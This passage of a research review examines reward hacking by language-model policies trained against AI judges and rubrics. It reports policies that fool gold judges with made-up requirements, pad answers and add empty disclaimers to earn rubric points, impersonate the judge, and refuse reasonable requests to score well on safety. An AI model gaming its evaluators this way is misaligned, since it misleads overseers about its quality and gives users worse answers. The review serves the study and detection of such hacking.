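The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold model. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges learned to give only a score, while others learned to write out reasoning like the gold model's before scoring. The researchers used the judges to train three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and had the gold model score each policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

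With the judges that gave only scores, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Neither a KL penalty nor grading criteria written by the gold model prevented the fall for the Llama policy trained with the largest judge.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only the scores would probably have thought that training had succeeded. But when the researchers read roughly 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the smaller reasoning judge, they found the same misleading strategy in all of them.

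They then tested this policy on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared pairs of responses to prompts from another source. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to o3. The gain still appeared with a different judge, set of prompts and scoring format, and only reading the outputs revealed that it was false.

The same policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which might have made a developer suspicious. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to add made-up requirements that its own response satisfied, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The scores alone were a reason for suspicion, because they almost equalled o3's, and such a large improvement in an 8-billion-parameter model is hard to believe.

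The gold model's instructions already required very low scores for responses designed to manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues rewrote these instructions to describe the specific pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

### Why did the gold model miss it?

The training of the reasoning judges may help explain why policies trained with them did well with the gold model. The researchers also trained some judges to match the gold model's scores without first imitating its reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, skipping this step barely changed agreement with the gold model, which was 85.1 instead of 85.9, where 100 is perfect. But policies trained with the new judges no longer did well with the gold model. Their gold scores rose and fell, much as they had with the judges that gave only scores.

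One plausible explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold model's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so an exploit that works on the judge is likely to work on the gold model too. Imitation would then have increased their shared error, making the gold model a weak check on that judge. This matters because developers often train a cheap judge on a stronger model's verdicts and then use the stronger model for evaluation.

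This explanation does not fully account for GPT-4.1, which took no part in training the judges. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and Liu and colleagues did not report Arena-Hard results with a judge from another company. Their experiment does not show whether such a judge would have detected the exploit.

The result has other limits. The policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which the researchers attribute to differences between the base models. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually scored worse under the gold model. The experiment shows that several checks can show the same false gain, but it does not measure how often this happens.

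### Do exploits transfer to judges from other companies?

The evidence is clearer in mathematics, where an exact check can establish which answers are wrong. In the experiment by Zhou, Llama and Gemma judges accepted more wrong answers after a Qwen policy had trained on its own judgements. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to accept an answer, the panel still accepted 55% of the policy's wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

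Using such a panel as the training judge made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Zhou argues that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a policy that learns to satisfy several of them also becomes more convincing to others.

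Transfer can also vary between runs of the same procedure. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma policy, the training judge's pass rate rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs. A separate Qwen judge accepted 35% of the policy's wrong answers before training. This share rose to 62% and 64% after two of the runs with an inflated pass rate, but did not rise after a run without inflation. A developer should therefore check each trained policy, even when an earlier run with the same settings was sound.

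Other exploits hardly transfer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics with Qwen judges of different sizes, then gave a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled those judges. On his scale, 0 means the Llama judge accepted these answers no more often than it normally accepted wrong answers, and 1 means it accepted all of them. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the answers counted as fooling the largest judge were correct and the automatic marking had misread them.

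This suggests that a stronger training judge may be harder to fool, but that the answers that do fool it are more likely to fool a checking judge too. Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the exploits that transferred came from training with reasoning judges. The evidence is thin, because Wang tested transfer to only one Llama judge and used policies with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

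Changing how the judge works can help more than using one from a different model family. When Zhou made the separate Qwen judge solve each problem itself before comparing answers, it accepted at most 1% of the wrong answers from the two inflated Gemma runs, instead of 62% and 64%. This requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can match exactly. On programming tasks, the method made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method is also hard to apply to essays or advice, which have no single correct version.

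### How many outputs should someone read?

For open-ended tasks, reading the policy's outputs may be the only way to discover an unexpected exploit, and it doesn't take long if the exploit is common. If an exploit appears in 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it appears in 1%, the sample needs about 300 responses for the same chance. A developer should sample responses from before and after any sudden rise in the score, and include those whose scores rose most.

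Reading the responses is less effective when the exploit looks like good work. In one of Wang's examples, a policy had to work out how many pictures three people drew altogether. It correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer, and a person skimming 60 responses could easily do the same.

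## Do gains on a rubric survive stronger graders and graders without the rubric?

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria for each prompt. The judge, often called a grader in this role, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted result becomes the reward. These verdicts are easier to inspect than a single overall score, which gives few clues about where the judge went wrong.

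Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it as

reward = [Σ w·g (criteria with w > 0) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (criteria with w < 0)] / Σ |w|,

where w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Positive weights belong to things a response should do, and negative weights to things it should avoid.

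Suppose someone asks about a bee sting that has made their throat swell. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for mentioning an adrenaline injector and 2 for listing other signs of an allergic reaction. Advising them to wait has a weight of −4, and a response gets 4 points for not doing so. A response that covers the injector and the signs and doesn't advise waiting, but never mentions an ambulance, scores (3 + 2 + 4) / 14, or 64%.

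HealthBench, which appeared earlier as a check on medical training, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for each of its 5,000 conversations. A response's score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The bee-sting response would get 5/10, or 50%. The formula matters when comparing published figures. Mahmoud and colleagues' starting policy scored 21.2% on HealthBench with the benchmark's formula and 47.4% with their own.

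A policy can earn undeserved points because the grader credits a criterion that the response does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. In an example of the second problem from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The response gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name, and a better grader using that rubric would give it full marks too.

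Mahmoud and colleagues studied grading errors and omissions in the rubrics separately. They had stronger models mark the trained policies' responses on the same rubrics, which exposes grading errors. They then had those models compare responses without the rubrics, which can expose omissions.

### The same rubric with stronger graders

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts, and a separate copy on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset whose criteria were generated by language models. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive.

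A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served only as a check. The three models come from different companies, which reduces the check's dependence on any one model family. On the starting policy's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, was mostly too generous. In science, judged against the panel, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

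To find out what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its responses to 300 test prompts at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They defined the exploitation rate as

(weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader credits it at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. Here is a small invented case:

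| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, before → after | Panel members that credit it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to stop taking the drug | 5 | Not met → met | 3 of 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 4 | Not met → met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains why the dose matters | 3 | Not met → met | 1 of 3 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | 3 | Met → met | 3 of 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 12. The panel unanimously rejects credits with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 33%. A majority vote would also reject the credit for explaining the dose, raising the rate to 58%, so requiring unanimous rejection gives a cautious estimate.

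These are the rates in the four main runs:

| Domain | GPT-4o-mini as training grader | GPT-OSS-120B as training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, most of the new credit late in training was undeserved by the panel's standard. The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it does not mean that 65% of the policy's total gain was false. The rate can also rise when real improvements become rarer, even if the number of false credits stays the same. If 40 of 100 new credits are false early on and 40 of 60 are false later, the rate rises from 40% to 67%.

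In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's scores rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36, while the training grader's score kept rising. Much of the gain on the rubric was therefore real. Mahmoud and colleagues could also locate the peak without the panel, using the self-internalization gap, a measure of the policy's own probabilities.

Each main run used a single random seed, so an unknown part of the differences between runs is due to chance. But the pattern under the weak medical grader recurred with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, whose exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. *Rubric Dropout* similarly compares a training judge with a stronger one from another family. Wang and colleagues plant known biases in the grader in a testbed called CHERRL.

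### How far can the panel be trusted?

A unanimous panel can still be wrong, as the nine judges tested by Kohli sometimes were. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each domain, using macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the panel's unanimous rejections scored just over 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating it as the weaker grader.

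But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. The panel rejects 15% to 21% of this grader's new credits in medicine, and some of those rejections may well be mistakes. The expert labels also covered older GPT-4 models' responses to different prompts, so they do not show how well the panel marks responses from a policy that was trained against a grader.

### Three kinds of grading error

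The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel disagreed. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe why each error had happened, then sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. It might state an outcome, for example, but not draw the distinction that the criterion also required.
- In 34.6%, the grader credited something the response had not said, either by inferring it from context or by overlooking a missing explanation.
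- In 29.4%, the grader accepted a related idea in place of the required one, or checked only that the response was on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both graders and changed little during training. The grading instructions already said to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so repeating this would probably not help much.

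Graders might be more accurate if they mark criteria one at a time. *RubricEval* (2026), which tested graders on 3,486 individual criteria, found this more accurate than marking a whole checklist at once, and asking for reasoning also improved accuracy. But when Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate marking on their medical labels, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. The choice of grader can matter much more. Gupta and Joshi report that the balanced accuracy of 18 graders on the harder RubricEval items ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

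### What does HealthBench add?

HealthBench provides a check with different prompts, different criteria and a different grader. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
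| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The weakly graded policy peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, according to the paper's published scores, although the paper's text gives the loss as a quarter. The other policy levelled off after step 350. This agrees with the panel's results and makes it less likely that they merely reflected the panel's own standard. However, the decline is only 1.5 points and comes from one run.

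HealthBench is a weaker check on what rubrics leave out, because it is also a rubric. The researchers classified 76.1% of its weight as rewarding a response for containing something, so longer responses have more chances to earn points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), answers to medical questions scored 0.59 points higher on the rubric for each doubling in length, even among answers to the same question marked by the same judge.

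A newer version, HealthBench Professional, adjusts scores for length. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of medical agents, reports a deduction of 2.94 percentage points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a higher rate, 7.84 points, to HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B's answers there averaged about 4,100 characters, so it lost roughly 16 points. It outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the adjustment but scored below both after it.

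The same calculation can be applied to the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, whose HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points in a fuller analysis while its answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The lower rate would remove about 4 points of that gain, and the higher rate would remove about 11, leaving a small loss. Neither rate was designed for this set of conversations, but the results show how much a HealthBench gain can depend on the size of the length penalty.

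### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then used 500 prompts to compare the starting policy with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong grader. The panel of three models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it compared the responses without them.

In the rubric-free comparison, each judge rated both responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The researchers repeated every comparison with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the results.

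| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Whether these changes amount to an improvement depends on what a reader values. Suppose a reader cares only about completeness and conciseness, and gives completeness a share p of the weight. The trained policy is better for this reader if

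1.07p > 2.91(1 − p),

which requires p to exceed 2.91/3.98, or 73%. A reader who cares only about completeness and correctness would need to give completeness just 44%. Conciseness therefore accounts for much of the loss, but not all of it. Without it, the average change across the other four qualities is still −0.26.

In comparisons without the rubric, the starting policy also beat the trained policy in the other three runs, although quality fell less with a strong grader. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the strongly graded science run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

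The reversal was milder on HealthBench prompts. The judges preferred the starting policy on 57% of prompts without a tie, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The policy's answers also grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times, which is a more likely reason for the milder reversal than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to those rubrics, but the policy did not train on them and the judges did not see them, so they cannot explain these ratings.

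### How neutral is a rubric-free judge?

The judges without the rubric still had general criteria to follow. A response could get top marks for conciseness only if "every sentence earns its place", and a long list with several errors was supposed to score below a shorter, fully accurate response. This wording closely matches the fault that the researchers suspected in the trained policy, so it may have increased the judges' preference for the starting policy.

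The correctness scale also counts false claims instead of measuring their share. One or two errors earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. If 5% of a policy's claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and an answer with 60 contains three. The longer answer would score two points lower although its claims are equally reliable. A patient might still prefer the answer with fewer errors, but a lower rating does not show that the policy's claims have become less reliable.

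Other judges without rubrics have shown the opposite tendency. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the preferred responses were systematically longer and tended to be rated lower for accuracy and harmlessness. Removing the rubric does not by itself make a judge better at assessing the intended quality. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, no people compared the two policies, so the 78.4% shows only what three models preferred under one set of instructions.

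*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) later found a similar reversal in medicine with other criteria. A Qwen3-4B policy, trained with three random seeds, improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians about what matters in a case. The same judge marked both sets, so the difference came from the criteria. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which asked that the referral not be buried in text.

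The study also had two judges compare the trained and untrained policies without a rubric. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained policy:

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges' scores indicated that training had helped in writing and dialogue. In science, a developer using only one of these judges would have reported either a near-total success or a clear failure, depending on the judge. Several judges and training runs now support the reversal in medicine, but this does not mean that every gain on a rubric disappears when the grader works without it.

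### Why do rubrics reward worse answers?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics specify what to include much more fully than what to avoid. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%.

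During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, the improvement on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the score. If the policy had failed every avoidance criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, for a net gain of 9 points.

Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, are easy to add to any answer, so a policy can meet more of a rubric's criteria without becoming safer. After training, the policy met 60.4% of the criteria for such disclaimers, up from 25.6%, but its rubric-free safety rating fell slightly.

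The evidence that the balance of the rubric caused this change is correlational. Across checkpoints, responses to the same prompt tended to be longer when they met more presence criteria (correlation 0.53). They also contained somewhat more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly varied. This pattern fits a policy that adds material to earn rubric points.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested the explanation by changing the reward. They split each response into roughly sentence-sized units and defined precision, P, as the share of units that were both necessary and correct. Recall, R, was the usual weighted share of criteria met. The new reward combined them as

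(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where a larger β gives more importance to recall. Take a response that meets 60% of its rubric in 40 sentences, of which 12 are necessary and correct. The standard reward is 0.6. With β = 1, the combined reward is only 0.4, because precision is 0.3. Cutting 20 useless sentences doubles precision and raises the combined reward to 0.6, while the standard reward stays the same.

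Ryu and colleagues used the same starting model as Mahmoud and colleagues. A policy trained with the standard reward won only 10.6% of medical comparisons with the starting policy, while one trained with the combined reward won 68.0%, with similar coverage of the rubric and much shorter responses. This is stronger evidence that the missing penalties matter, because Ryu and colleagues changed the reward directly. But they also used the same rubric-free instructions, whose criteria largely match the qualities that the new reward adds. The policy trained with the combined reward still beat the starting policy when they changed those instructions.

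*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the decline to adding up points. In a sum, easy criteria can make up for a missed essential one, as when the bee-sting response earned 64% without mentioning an ambulance. The researchers kept the wording of the medical criteria but grouped them, and gave a group credit only if all its criteria were met. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physician criteria. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing, so padding alone does not explain the decline. The full method, which also adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, scored 36.8 on the physician criteria, compared with 26.0 for the standard reward. The untrained model still scored far higher, at 54.1, although its cautious answers met fewer of the other criteria.

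### Findings from other rubric training

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (August 2026), Shan and Shao describe three ways a policy can exploit a rubric's wording, and place the results of Mahmoud and colleagues among them. A policy can pad its answers to seem complete. It can satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, for instance by refusing reasonable requests to score well on safety. It can also repeat the rubric's language without doing the work, such as by stating that it has ensured safety. Shan and Shao regard overoptimization in general as well established, but present this grouping as their own synthesis of the literature.

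The survey also lists gains that other researchers have reported, including a 31% relative improvement on HealthBench for a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with rubric rewards. Such a gain alone is little evidence of better overall quality. The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved its HealthBench score by a relative 45%, but judges without a rubric more often preferred its answers from before training.

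How developers write the rubric also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training on rubrics written with the help of reference answers, and 32.0 after training on rubrics written without them. Shan and Shao describe a model that learned to write rubrics for judges of different sizes. With a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, it wrote more precise criteria, and the resulting policies were better than those trained with judges of up to 32 billion. Precise wording leaves less for a grader to infer, which may prevent some of the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but it can't make up for criteria that nobody thought to include. Shan and Shao suggest scoring each response against several plausible rubrics so that a policy can't rely on the gaps in any one of them, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

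## What do tasks with checkable answers show about judge scores?

When two judges disagree about whether the trained policy is better than the starting policy, a third judge can't settle which of them is right, but on some tasks a program can. For example, researchers can train a policy on a judge's verdicts on mathematics problems with known answers, then count how many of the answers the judge accepted are correct.

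Researchers keep the correct answers out of the prompts, the judge's instructions and the reward. At intervals during training, a program compares the policy's final answers with the correct ones. The experiment stands in for tasks that have no answer key, because a developer who had the answers to a real task would train on them.

When Zhou trained a policy on its own verdicts, the judge's pass rate rose by 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed flat. A control run that used the correct answers as the reward, and kept everything else the same, raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than one point. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

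The control can also indicate that something other than the judge limited the gains. Wang tested two small policies in 12 pairings with judges, and no pairing raised average accuracy by more than 4 points. With correct answers as the reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges had probably limited its gain. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy gained only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its accuracy may have stayed flat under a judge because the training was too short.

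Even with an answer key, measured accuracy depends on how the policy produces its answers. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. When Wang measured accuracy with this random sampling, the larger policy had gained 23 points after 50 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge. When the policy always chose its most probable next word, the gain was 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy's answers less random, and a developer could have got much of the benefit by changing a sampling setting.

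### A stronger policy with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues designed their experiment to resemble a future in which an older model supervises the training of a more capable one. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The judge, whose weights stayed fixed, voted on each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes.

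The researchers compared this plain form of AI feedback with debate. In debate, the policy also learns to act as a critic and write a short argument against the solution. The judge reads both before voting, and the critic's reward is the share of votes that the solution did not get. Another run based the reward on the correct answers.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
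|---|---|---|
| Judge's votes on the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge's votes after reading a trained critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between plain AI feedback and correct answers, since

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45.

This percentage is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from a single run. If that figure were one point lower, the critic would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it were one point higher, 37%. The evidence that the critic helped at all is stronger, although the researchers warn that their 99.9% probability estimate is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

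Plain AI feedback at first raised the policy's accuracy well above the judge's own, so a judge's feedback can improve a policy for a while even on problems the judge often can't solve. But later the policy learned to impersonate the judge and to declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited it to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have kept it from explaining subtle errors. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than asking about one solution at a time, apparently because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

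### The Matthews correlation coefficient

A rising reward and a falling accuracy show that something has gone wrong, but not how well the judge still separates correct answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, and they count a fall in it during training as reward hacking. It uses four counts:

- true positives (TP), correct answers that the judge accepts
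- false negatives (FN), correct answers that it rejects
- false positives (FP), wrong answers that it accepts
- true negatives (TN), wrong answers that it rejects.

The coefficient is

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It equals 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions before and after training and gets 700 right both times:

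| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 630 | 680 |
| False negatives | 70 | 20 |
| False positives | 90 | 210 |
| True negatives | 210 | 90 |
| Pass rate | 72% | 89% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Before training, the coefficient is (630 · 210 − 90 · 70) / √(720 · 700 · 300 · 280), or 0.61. After training, it is (680 · 90 − 210 · 20) / √(890 · 700 · 300 · 110), or 0.40. The pass rate has risen by 17 points, but the number of correct answers has not changed.

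This would look less serious if measured by the judge's plain agreement with the answer key, which falls only from 84% to 77%. But a judge that accepted every answer would still agree with the key 70% of the time, even though its coefficient would be zero by convention.

The pass rate before training also looks better than it should. It is within two points of the true accuracy, yet the judge is wrong about 160 answers. Its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. Zhou writes the relationship as

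pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR,

where a is the policy's accuracy, FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR is the share of correct answers that it rejects. In the example, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.19 because FPR rises from 30% to 70% and FNR falls from 10% to 3%.

The formula also limits the gap to 1 − a, so a policy that is nearly always right leaves little room for reward hacking. Zhou found no inflated pass rate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the policy started at 89% there, so the gap could not have exceeded 11 points. Finding no reward hacking on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that there would be none on a harder test with the same judge.

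The Matthews coefficient has a weakness because it depends on how many answers are correct. If the policy in the example improved to 900 correct answers and the judge kept its original error rates, the coefficient would fall from 0.61 to 0.49 without any reward hacking. This matters little for the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, because a rise in accuracy from 65% to 73% with the same error rates would lower the coefficient by only about 0.01. When accuracy changes a lot, a developer should also report FPR and FNR.

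### Why nobody could have picked the best checkpoint

Kenton and colleagues found the 72.6% peak by checking accuracy against known answers throughout training. Without those answers, a developer would have had only the reward, which kept rising on held-out problems too. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have selected a late one, after accuracy had fallen. The developer also couldn't have calculated the Matthews coefficient, which requires the same answers.

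The developer also could not have copied the stopping point from a similar run, because one that worked for one judge and dataset could be much too late for another. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, reward hacking began sooner. It also happened faster when they trained on a fifth of the problems.

Wang recorded when the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. In 33 of 42 runs, this happened before the accuracy of the policy's training samples peaked, so even a reliable warning of the rise would not have identified the peak. Stopping at the first clear sign of hacking would have given up some improvement in that accuracy, though much of the improvement came from less random sampling.

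The critic's practical benefit is therefore larger than the 2-point difference between the peaks. A developer using plain AI feedback would probably have missed the 72.6% peak, while one using debate could have stopped at almost any late point and stayed close to 74.7%.

### Do win rates track standard benchmarks?

Most AI-feedback training is for open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Developers can still test the trained policy on separate questions that have one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) follows a common routine. It reports win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, then runs six benchmarks, including school mathematics and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. These benchmarks are meant to detect an "alignment tax", a loss of general ability caused by preference training.

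*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large comparison of the two kinds of score. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with reference answers. With so few models, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so these figures alone are weak evidence.

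Their training comparison is more useful here. They started with Llama-3-8B models fine-tuned on example answers and trained them further with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of model-rated preferences. One model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. Its average score on instruction-following tests rose from 36.6 to 38.5, within the margin of error, and its score on knowledge tests fell from 23.6 to 21.8. In the other two models they tested, Arena-Hard scores also rose, while knowledge scores fell by 1.0 and 1.8 points.

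Feuer and colleagues also showed why a win rate can miss such a loss. They altered a model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The Arena-Hard score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in every answer, and by 96% when they made the answers sarcastic without changing the facts. With a judge that penalizes errors so lightly, a small drop in a policy's accuracy will hardly change its win rate.

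*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares sources of feedback by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on preferences from two reward models, from a larger Qwen model used as a judge in two ways, and from checklists written for each request. One test was IFEval, which has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words.

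| Source of preferences | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.5 | 51.3 | 72.5 | 75.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 44.8 | 55.1 | 68.0 | 75.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 37.6 | 50.8 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Judge rating four qualities | 33.7 | 52.8 | 69.1 | 71.5 |
| Judge giving one overall score | 28.8 | 51.0 | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| Checklists | 36.2 | 54.6 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

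The Skywork policy had the largest gain on AlpacaEval and the largest loss on strict IFEval. But it improved slightly on the loose version of IFEval, which allows small departures such as an extra opening line or some formatting. The strict score therefore probably fell mainly because the policy had started adding introductions or bold text that broke the instructions on a literal reading. A person may not mind an extra opening line, but it could break a program that expects only the requested output.

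The individual differences are also fairly small for 541 prompts, since a score near 70% has a margin of error of almost 4 points. All four sources other than checklists lowered the strict score, which is more convincing than any single drop.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) found an even weaker link between the two kinds of score. Across seven standard training methods, the win rate against the starting model ranged from 33% to 88%, while IFEval accuracy stayed between 52.3% and 54.9%. SimPO, a relative of DPO, had twice DPO's win rate but a slightly lower IFEval score. The win rate was calculated from the probabilities the models gave to existing responses, not from a judge reading new ones. Its labels came from the same model family that selected data for the study's own method. This win rate is therefore an extreme case of a measure tied to the training pipeline.

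Judge scores and scores on checkable tasks can also rise together. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that preference training raised the open model Tülu 3's AlpacaEval win rate from 12.4% to 33.5%, its IFEval score from 72.8% to 81.1% and its accuracy on school mathematics from 76.2% to 84.3%. Together, these three results are much better evidence of improvement than the win rate alone.

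### Checkable scores can be over-optimized too

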